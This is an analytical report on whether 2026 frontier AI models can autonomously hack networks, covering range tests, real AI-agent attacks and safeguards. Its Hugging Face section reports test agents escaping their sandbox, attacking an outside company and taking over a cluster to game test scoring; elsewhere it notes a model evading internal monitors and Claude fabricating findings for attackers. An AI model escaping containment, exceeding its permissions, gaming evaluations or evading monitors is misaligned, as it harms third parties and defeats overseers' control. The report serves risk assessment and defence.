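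GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this network, so it is quite reliable there. If its true success rate were below about 78%, twelve successes in a row would have had less than a 5% chance. But these runs don't show what share of other networks it could take over.

AISI was struck that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. AISI had expected the range to last as a test for some time. The range took five months to build, and some press coverage contrasted this with the five hours of the fastest run. Thesis9 rightly objects that this compares making a test with passing it. The build time does not show how long a human attacker would need.

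### The limits of Zero Energy

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. This matters a lot for judging what the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra, but hardly at all for METR's threshold, which concerns the most a model can do.

A mistake in the set-up is a bigger problem because it gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but AISI considers that they effectively began like an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The next version of the range will test starts from outside and inside the network separately.

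Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI points out that a smaller network has fewer ways in but is easier to navigate. Automated security controls were running, but no staff were watching or responding, so the test doesn't show whether models could stay hidden, keep their access or do damage on a live network.

In the passages that KBY Technologies quotes, the NCSC warns against treating the result as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the agency considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into the networks of some British organisations, particularly those that don't meet official security standards. It adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

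An exercise at the AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that the basic skill models show in simulations carries over to real systems. AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for weaknesses in the institute's research platform. For under £150, one model found a chain of five steps that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' data. AISI reports that the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Nobody had planted the weakness, but AISI was searching its own system, so the exercise isn't evidence about a hostile attack.

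### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI made its own judgement about GPT-6 Astra three months before AISI published. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest level, after a few days of strong test results. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated this conclusion when the company released the model two days later.

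OpenAI gave two kinds of evidence. The first was a set of automated tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an online analysis of the model. This score is a better guide to how Astra would do with flaws that weren't in its training data. But during that test it also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

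The other, more impressive evidence came from assessments led by human experts. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, which are among the most carefully protected programs in ordinary use. It turned the flaws into working exploits and gained control of the underlying computer through the browser.

OpenAI's definition requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, and two programs are not many, even if both run on large numbers of machines. But a complete new attack on a hardened target also meets the definition, and Thesis9 reports that AISI considers Zero Energy to demonstrate this. The rating therefore looks sounder now than in September.

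Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is harder to reconcile with it. Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave the model 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, again without planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

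Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. Yet Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular had turned off one of the browser's main protections for the challenge, but OpenAI's experts reported that Astra also got past that kind of protection.

The two companies may have given the model different amounts of help and computing power, or they may mean different things by "hardened". The Frontier Model Forum had warned that the word has no agreed meaning. The difficulty labels are also doubtful, because both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

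### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't restrict access the way a company can with a model that runs on its own computers. Users can also remove the safeguards, so a test without safeguards shows roughly what attackers would have.

The best open-weight models are some months behind closed ones. In tests by the AI Security Institute, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. In July, a joint assessment by the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models.

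If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one should match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies. Both dates are uncertain, because the AI Security Institute cautions that its comparison can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

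### Autonomy

In the Zero Energy runs, people chose the target, gave the model a goal and placed it on the network, then typically left it alone for 15 hours. METR never defined "autonomously", but the model acted autonomously by any reasonable definition in the part of an attack that the test covered.

The best models can now also complete long operations. On Irregular's benchmark of multi-stage operations, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. GPT-5.3 Codex, from early 2026, completed none of the scenarios in a similar Irregular benchmark.

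Breaking in from outside is the one stage of an attack that remains unproven. A model that can write working browser exploits can presumably get into some networks, but OpenAI's experts led the assessment of that ability, so it is weaker evidence of autonomy than AISI's runs. Many attackers wouldn't be held back much if models couldn't break in. A criminal who has bought stolen login details, for example, can already get in and could leave the rest to the model.

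### Sophistication

The evidence is much more uneven for the abilities that make a state's attacks sophisticated:

| Ability | Evidence from tests |
|---|---|
| Finding new flaws | Strong: zero-days in browsers, an operating system and a database |
| Coordination | Good within one network; no test across many organisations |
| Adaptation | The models recover from failed steps, but nobody was opposing them |
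| Stealth | Weak: GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52% of Irregular's evasion tasks |
| Persistence | Not tested in these ranges |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at Irregular's short tasks in attacking networks and exploiting flaws, but its success rate on evasion tasks was only 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. At that rate, an operation that required three evasion tasks in a row, with no retries, would succeed about one time in seven. This fits the NCSC's view that defenders could probably detect these attacks, and it is far short of the stealth of the SolarWinds intruders, who went unnoticed for months.

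The April wording also requires the scale of a state operation, which a test on a single small network can't show. The $10 million budget of an OC4 operation, the level of many leading state groups, would pay for about 60,000 runs at $168 each. But none of these tests measures whether a model could combine thousands of such runs into one campaign with a single purpose.

### Cost

AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, which would cost $1,200 at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used for a penetration tester. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder. On that basis, the $168 cost of using GPT-6.2 Astra is at most a seventh of what an expert would cost.

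The $168 excludes the work of setting up the test and checking the results. It also reflects a 100% success rate, which is unrealistic against defenders who respond. But if only one attempt in ten succeeded, each success would still cost $1,680, the same as 28 hours of an expert's time. The cost condition is probably met by a comfortable margin, at least for attackers who can tolerate being noticed.

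AI models may not have met METR's condition in April. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that one attempted attack with Mythos Preview cost $5,000 to $10,000. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, so each success would have cost between $17,000 and $33,000, compared with $1,200 for a person. These figures are rough because the cost estimate and the success rate come from different sources. Still, they suggest that the first model able to complete a whole attack was far too expensive to meet the condition, and that a later model met it within about seven months. The price is still falling. GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, solved the same range for 61% less.

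### A verdict on each wording

The judgements below are for the best models of December 2026, with their safeguards off:

| Wording | Reached? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Undecided | Little evidence of stealth, persistence or scale |
| August 2025 and tier 1, test | Yes | Models solve AISI's eight- to twelve-hour tasks almost every time |
| August 2025 and tier 1, definition | Probably | Cheap, autonomous takeover of a network; damage untested |
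| Tier 2, test | Undecided | Too few challenges that take experts 40 hours |
| Tier 2, definition | Probably, on unwatched networks | Long attacks across several systems, but no defenders |

The tier 1 definition requires "damaging" attacks, and no laboratory test does damage. But an intruder who controls an office network can copy or scramble its files without much further skill, so the missing step is small. This argument would be much weaker for damage to physical equipment, where an intruder who controls the office network still has most of the work left to do.

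Zero Energy might count as one 40-hour challenge, if an expert would need at least twice as long for it as for The Last Ones. One challenge isn't enough for METR's tier 2 test, however many times a model solves it. The tier 2 definition itself refers to campaigns lasting several days, which makes sense only if it means the time people would take. If it meant the model's own working time, GPT-6.2 Astra would be further from the threshold than GPT-6 Astra, despite being the better model, because it finished in under sixteen hours while GPT-6 Astra's median run took almost two days.

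The results rule out one reason for doubting that models could reach the threshold as worded in April, namely that they couldn't find their own way through a carefully designed network. The remaining doubts are about what happens when skilled people are looking for the intruder. To resolve them, testers would need a range with an active security team, and an attack that starts outside the network and lasts long enough for staying hidden to matter.

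## What have attacks by AI agents outside the laboratory shown?

The laboratory ranges had no staff who could notice an intruder and remove it. Real organisations often do, and AI agents have attacked many of them since 2025. People still made some of the decisions in nearly all the documented cases, and the exception was an accident during testing.

| Targets | Who directed the attack | AI's share of the work | Known result | Main evidence |
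|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 companies and agencies, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | 80–90% | A handful of intrusions | Report by the AI's developer |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nobody | All | Access to internal data and login details | Victim, developer and outside investigators |
| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Unknown; experts suspect China | Much of it | 85 accounts, 2,500 personnel records | Security company and a ministry |
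| Hundreds of organisations, from September 2026 | Chinese state-aligned group | Unclear | Lasting access at many of them | Microsoft's investigation |
| US agencies, reported late 2026 | Probably China-linked hackers | Unclear | Access to systems that the CIA and FBI use | Unnamed officials |
| Central Asian governments, reported November 2026 | Suspected Kazakhstan-linked group | Parts of the operation | Stolen government documents | The attackers' own exposed server |

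### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic could confirm only "a handful" of successful intrusions, or about one target in five if "a handful" means about six.

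People picked the targets. Claude then did most of the work of breaking into the networks, exploring them and sorting the stolen data, but it stopped at certain points for a person's approval. In two examples Anthropic describes in detail, Claude worked for three to ten hours in all, and the operators for 7 to 30 minutes. Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. If people also did 10–20% of the skilled work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations.

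The real saving was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. Irregular points out that the checking slowed the campaign, and Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders can't easily check the 80–90% figure, because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own systems. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. These are good evidence that software was running the model, but weaker evidence that people did so little of the work, because Anthropic sees only what happens in Claude. Irregular accepts the overall account, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Irregular worked from Anthropic's report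 and tests models for AI companies.

Irregular also notes that the attackers relied on familiar open-source tools. Anthropic's report treats this as a reason to take the campaign more seriously, though it might make the campaign look less impressive. Its reasoning is that if ordinary tools are enough once a model links them together, less skilled groups could copy the approach.

### The Hugging Face incident

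In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know whose model was behind the attack. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its. While OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards, they had got out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

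According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, although GPT-5.6 Sol took part. The agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data and login details. The security company Elastic notes that the only customer content they reached was solutions to hacking tests, in five datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services.

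The agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. This resembles METR's April 2025 scenario of an AI taking over computing clusters. But OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity the same day and began stopping the tests.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They counted about 700 agents in the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make the answers look legitimate. OpenAI says its version of the scoring didn't include the check the agents were trying to fool, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

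This is by far the best-documented case, because the victim, the developer and outside investigators all published accounts. But the outside investigators studied only the week from 7 to 13 July and relied on records from OpenAI.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, one level below Critical, and the model never completed AISI's Zero Energy range. The research model may simply have been better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the agents also shared discoveries and divided the work, which OpenAI thinks let them do far more than any one could alone. A developer that tests one agent at a time could therefore underestimate what hundreds can do together.

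Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, partly by using its own AI. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis, so it used an open-weight model. OpenAI did not find out that its agents were responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked.

### State hackers and criminals in 2026

The attack on Taiwan's government lasted four days, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). The chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center believes it is the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. But Taiwan's digital ministry described a "hybrid approach" that combined AI agents with conventional hacking. The ministry's description deserves more weight because it comes from an investigation. Dream, the Israeli company that discovered the attack, also credits the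 agents with much, rather than all, of the intrusion.

Several later cases involved an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released for defensive use. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that Microsoft found a Chinese state-aligned group had used the tool against organisations worldwide since September. Most of the attempts failed, but some successful ones gave the group far-reaching rights inside the victim's systems in less than three hours.

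The evidence for the American cases is weaker. Officials told The New York Times that China-linked hackers had probably used the same tool to breach several agencies. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says that the FBI did not immediately respond to questions, CISA declined to comment, and Beijing denies such accusations. It is unclear how serious the breaches were.

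Constantin (2026) explains in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that Artex typically tries many exploits for known flaws that the target hasn't fixed. The head of an American offensive hacking company said that the tool's speed reduces its stealth and depth.

In the Central Asian case, the operator sent instructions to an AI agent from a phone (Antoniuk, 2026, *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*). The agent could run some potentially destructive commands without approval. Such an arrangement can save a great deal of labour. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used twelve agents against organisations in eleven countries.

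Criminals use AI agents too. The Hacker News reports that one compromised thousands of login details in under six hours (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). An FBI alert describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which criminals took the personal information of about 67,000 people (reprinted in Salina Post, *FBI warning*, 2026).

### How most attackers use AI

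These cases aren't typical. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts and found that 69% had used AI to develop attack tools, mostly malicious software, but only 6.5% had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Microsoft likewise observed in March 2026 that most malicious use of AI centred on producing text, code or media. In April, Microsoft (2026) judged that attackers' techniques were fundamentally the same, but that their precision, speed and volume had changed.

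Misuse was becoming more dangerous, though. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase. The study ended in March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it can't show how attackers use models that can complete whole attacks. Verizon, an American telecoms company, included some of the same results in its 2026 report on data breaches, so its report isn't independent evidence for them.

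Many attackers have little need for advanced abilities because they can still get in through old, unpatched flaws. The NCSC sees even state-linked hackers doing this, and the Chinese engineer's tool relies on such flaws. A model could therefore do a lot of harm without finding any new flaws. METR's later wordings allow for this better than its April wording.

### How far the attacks meet METR's definition

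Only the Hugging Face agents clearly acted autonomously, and they went further than METR requires, since no person chose the target. People kept some control in the other cases, but this doesn't prove that the models needed human control. A spy agency has good reason to approve risky steps itself, because one mistake could expose the operation.

The evidence of sophistication is mixed. The Hugging Face agents found and used zero-days, and hundreds of them coordinated, but a defender caught them within days. Anthropic wrote that the 2025 group reached a scale "typically associated with nation-state campaigns", which is almost METR's phrase. But a state's hackers were running that campaign, so it doesn't show what the model could have done alone. It is also little help in judging whether an AI could stay hidden for months, because the hackers appear to have handed their access to other teams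 for longer operations.

Very little has been published about what these attacks cost. The attack on Hugging Face used 700 agents. If ten experts could have done the same job in a 40-hour week at $60 an hour, they would have cost $24,000, or about $34 per agent. The agents may well have cost more than that, because OpenAI had given some of them far larger computing budgets than its customers can use. Attackers who keep using agents presumably find them worth the money, but this doesn't show that agents cost no more than experts, since a state might pay much more than an expert's wage.

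The known damage consists mostly of stolen data, and no public account puts the losses anywhere near METR's $10 billion. The hackers who attacked Taiwan's government took 2,500 personnel records, while the breach of the US personnel office affected about 21.5 million people. But harm from espionage can take years to appear, so the low figures are only weak evidence against METR's scenario of stolen secrets.

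### Attacks that nobody has reported

The small number of public cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. A case becomes public only if somebody detects the intrusion, recognises that an AI carried it out and publishes the finding, and any of these steps can fail. As an illustration with invented figures, if 50% of attacks were detected, 20% of those were recognised as the work of an AI and 20% of those were published, only 2% of attacks would become public, and ten known cases would suggest about 500 attacks.

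Victims usually can't see the model behind an attack, as Hugging Face discovered. AI companies see only how their own models are used, and Irregular points out that attackers can spread the work across several providers so that none sees more than a fragment. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider sees anything. Researchers learned of the Central Asian operation partly by luck, because the attackers had left a server exposed, a mistake that a more careful group might have avoided.

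Officials know of more attacks than they have described. In December 2026 CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, against federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI's warning that week did not name the agencies or the attackers.

Reports can also overstate AI's role in an attack. AI developers and security companies have a reason to emphasise it, because reporting a new kind of attack attracts attention. Victims may also mistake ordinary automation for AI. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's term for AI, lists fast decisions among the signs of an AI agent, but conventional attack software is also fast.

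## What should happen once a model reaches the threshold?

A threshold is useful only if reaching it changes what the developer does. METR therefore attached safeguards to both tiers of its November 2025 template, with a deadline for each:

| Deadline | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before development begins | Protection of the weights against most attackers (SL3) | Protection against skilled state attackers and against the model copying itself out (SL4); notice to government cyber agencies |
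| Before the developer uses the model | Nothing extra | Full hacking ability only for vetted teams; isolated testing; monitoring of all use |
| Before release | Identity checks for advanced hacking work; monitoring; best-effort refusals and filters | Background checks; real-time monitoring; usage limits; direct contact with cyber agencies; normally no open weights |

The best models of December 2026 pass the tier 1 test and probably meet the tier 2 definition on unmonitored networks. A cautious developer using the template would therefore need the tier 2 safeguards now. METR warns that even these may not be enough.

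### What each safeguard is for

Identity checks take away an attacker's anonymity. In METR's example, the developer sends hacking requests from unidentified users to a weaker model, so those users can still use the strong one for everything else. Monitoring catches people who pass the check and then misuse the model, and the developer can ban them or report them to the police. Training the model to refuse harmful requests and using filters to screen requests and answers block much of the remaining misuse.

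"Best-effort" is a low standard. For chemical and biological weapons, METR's template requires testers to spend thousands of hours looking for a general way round the safeguards without finding one. METR doesn't explain the difference, but the likely reason is that many security workers need a model's help with hacking, while hardly anyone has a legitimate need for help with such weapons.

At tier 2, notifying agencies such as CISA and the NCSC gives them time to prepare before the model exists. Testing the model in isolation protects outsiders from it. The Hugging Face incident shows why isolation is needed, and suggests that METR requires it too late, because OpenAI had rated one of the models involved below its top level. It would be safer to isolate every model during hacking tests, whatever its tier.

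Usage limits should stop a customer from running a long campaign, but they are hard to set. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15 hours to take over AISI's hardest network, and a legitimate programming task can run for as long. The developer therefore has to recognise hacking first and apply the limit only to that.

### Protecting the weights

SL3 and SL4 come from RAND's report on model theft, which sets out five security levels, one for each of its attacker categories. SL1 is for amateurs. Each higher level includes the measures of the levels below it:

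| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in most of their standard operations | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
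| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

Limiting how fast data can leave helps because frontier models take up terabytes of storage. If a model fills two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, copying it takes 23 days, and somebody may notice the theft in that time. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work and how much they would hinder legitimate use. They disagreed even more about what SL4 and SL5 require. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

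RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and METR doesn't require it. But SL4 protects only against a leading state's standard operations, and such a state might well mount a top-priority operation to steal a model that can do the work of elite hacking teams.

Even SL4 may be beyond most companies. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and model weights, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. OpenAI reports that it introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the saved versions of Astra, but these two measures alone don't show which level the company has reached.

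### Restrictions on Mythos, Fable and Astra

Anthropic's releases in 2026 came close to METR's example of sending risky requests to a weaker model. About 200 organisations had early access to Mythos Preview, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable is for the public and has strong safeguards, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to trusted partners. When Fable's filters block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. These filters are triggered by the content of the request, whereas METR's example depends on who the user is.

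Anthropic kept this division for version 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

OpenAI delayed Astra, its first model rated Critical. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back a large training run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. It released Astra on 3 September but at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. It planned to extend this access to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Astra refuses a wider range of requests if an account looks risky.

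Both companies thus adopted user vetting similar to METR's. Monitoring may become harder, though. When testers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors, and its written reasoning revealed less about wrongdoing than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. But OpenAI found Astra less likely to break safety rules.

### The government's part

Under METR's template, the developer informs the government but decides on release itself. The American government took a much larger role on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an order asking agencies to set up a framework for voluntary early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release, according to Fortune (2026). The order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

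Ten days later the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

Two White House offices also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI first released the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The limits ended in July. A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed approval, saying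 that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI had agreed to the request but said, according to DW, that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to make that power temporary and subject to court review. It also wants the government to disclose each decision.

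The Anthropic case supports that argument. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and outsiders have no published standard for judging who was right. The administration reportedly completed its framework in August and kept it secret. A public threshold, even one as imperfect as METR's, would at least give companies and courts a standard for testing the government's decisions.

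### Requests that look alike

People may ask a model for exactly the same help whether they want to fix a flaw or exploit it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a developer often needs to know who is asking and what the target is to recognise malicious intent.

Suppose that one hacking request in 1,000 is malicious, and that a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 5% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 95 malicious ones and 4,995 legitimate ones, so 98% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Anthropic knowingly accepted wrongly blocking some requests with Fable, setting its filters to block many that were probably harmless, as well as searches for flaws that might have been defensive. OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work.

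Identity checks can considerably reduce the number of wrongly blocked requests. If the developer vets the users who make 80% of the legitimate requests and exempts them from the filter, the number falls from 4,995 to 999. But applicants can forge credentials or change jobs, and some insiders are dishonest. The Forum adds that manual vetting is hard to scale and that small organisations may lack the resources to pass it. These organisations could include the small water utilities where hackers reached the controllers directly from the internet.

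A developer can help such organisations by searching for flaws on their behalf, without giving them access to the model. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, announced that it would scan open-source projects if their maintainers wanted it to, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The projects' users would benefit from any repairs without being vetted.

Safeguards also fail sometimes. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust against people who try to bypass its safeguards. When OpenAI tested such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If separate filters stopped 90% of what Astra let through, less than 1% of forbidden requests would succeed. The true figure could be higher, because a request that gets past Astra may be more likely to get past the filters too.

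Attackers must spend time and money getting around even imperfect safeguards, which affects whether a model meets METR's cost condition. A model that costs less than a human expert in laboratory tests may cost more than the expert once a criminal has to get around its safeguards. Criminals can avoid that expense if they can download an equally good model.

### How soon open models follow

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models at six to seven months in October 2026. The best open-weight model on its index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Other estimates are similar or somewhat shorter. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

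Z.ai's own results make the gap look smaller. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws, so Epoch AI's estimate is probably a better guide to the overall gap.

Z.ai was worried enough about GLM-5.3 to hold back its weights for two weeks while selected partners tested it, and then published them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is long enough to warn some software makers, but hardly long enough for their customers to install the fixes. Once the weights are public, attackers may not have to remove safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

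The debate over access to Mythos still matters, although Uren (2026) argues in Lawfare's security newsletter that open-weight progress has made it moot. Epoch AI estimates that attackers won't have an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra before March 2027. Until then, most attackers who want Astra's full ability have to get past OpenAI's vetting or safeguards, or steal the weights. A theft could end the defenders' head start at once, so there is good reason to protect the weights even if open models will catch up anyway.

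When open models catch up with closed ones, they may also be cheaper. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attempt on one of the institute's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far as Opus 4.5. An attacker who couldn't afford the closed model might therefore be able to afford its open equivalent.

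### What the time is worth

The six or seven months gained through restrictions help only to the extent that defenders repair systems in that time. Suppose a new model can find a certain set of flaws, and the share of affected systems still open to attack halves every two months. After six and a half months, about 11% remain open. If the share halves only once a year, 69% remain open, and the restrictions have achieved fairly little.

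If defenders in the faster case get the model two months after its release, 21% of the systems are still open to attack when the open-weight equivalent arrives, about twice as many as without the delay. Vetting defenders before the release would avoid much of that delay. METR's early notice could also help. If development took six months, agencies would have about a year in all to hire staff and take vulnerable equipment off the internet, although they couldn't use the model to search for flaws until it existed.

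Finding flaws quickly can backfire if repairs reach users slowly. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Software makers therefore need to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Widely used software is a sensible place to start, because a single repair can protect millions of computers.

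Repairs won't stop an intruder who has bought stolen login details, so organisations also need people to watch their networks. Monitoring may be the best use of the time, since evading detection was one of GPT-6 Astra's weaker skills in tests. Utilities that can't replace old equipment within months can at least practise running it by hand.

METR doesn't specify when a developer may relax its restrictions. A fixed date would be a poor rule because it ignores how many systems are still open to attack. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, restrictions on the closed model do little to stop attackers but still hinder defenders. Developers should therefore give more defenders access as open models catch up, and finish vetting them before an equally capable one is available.
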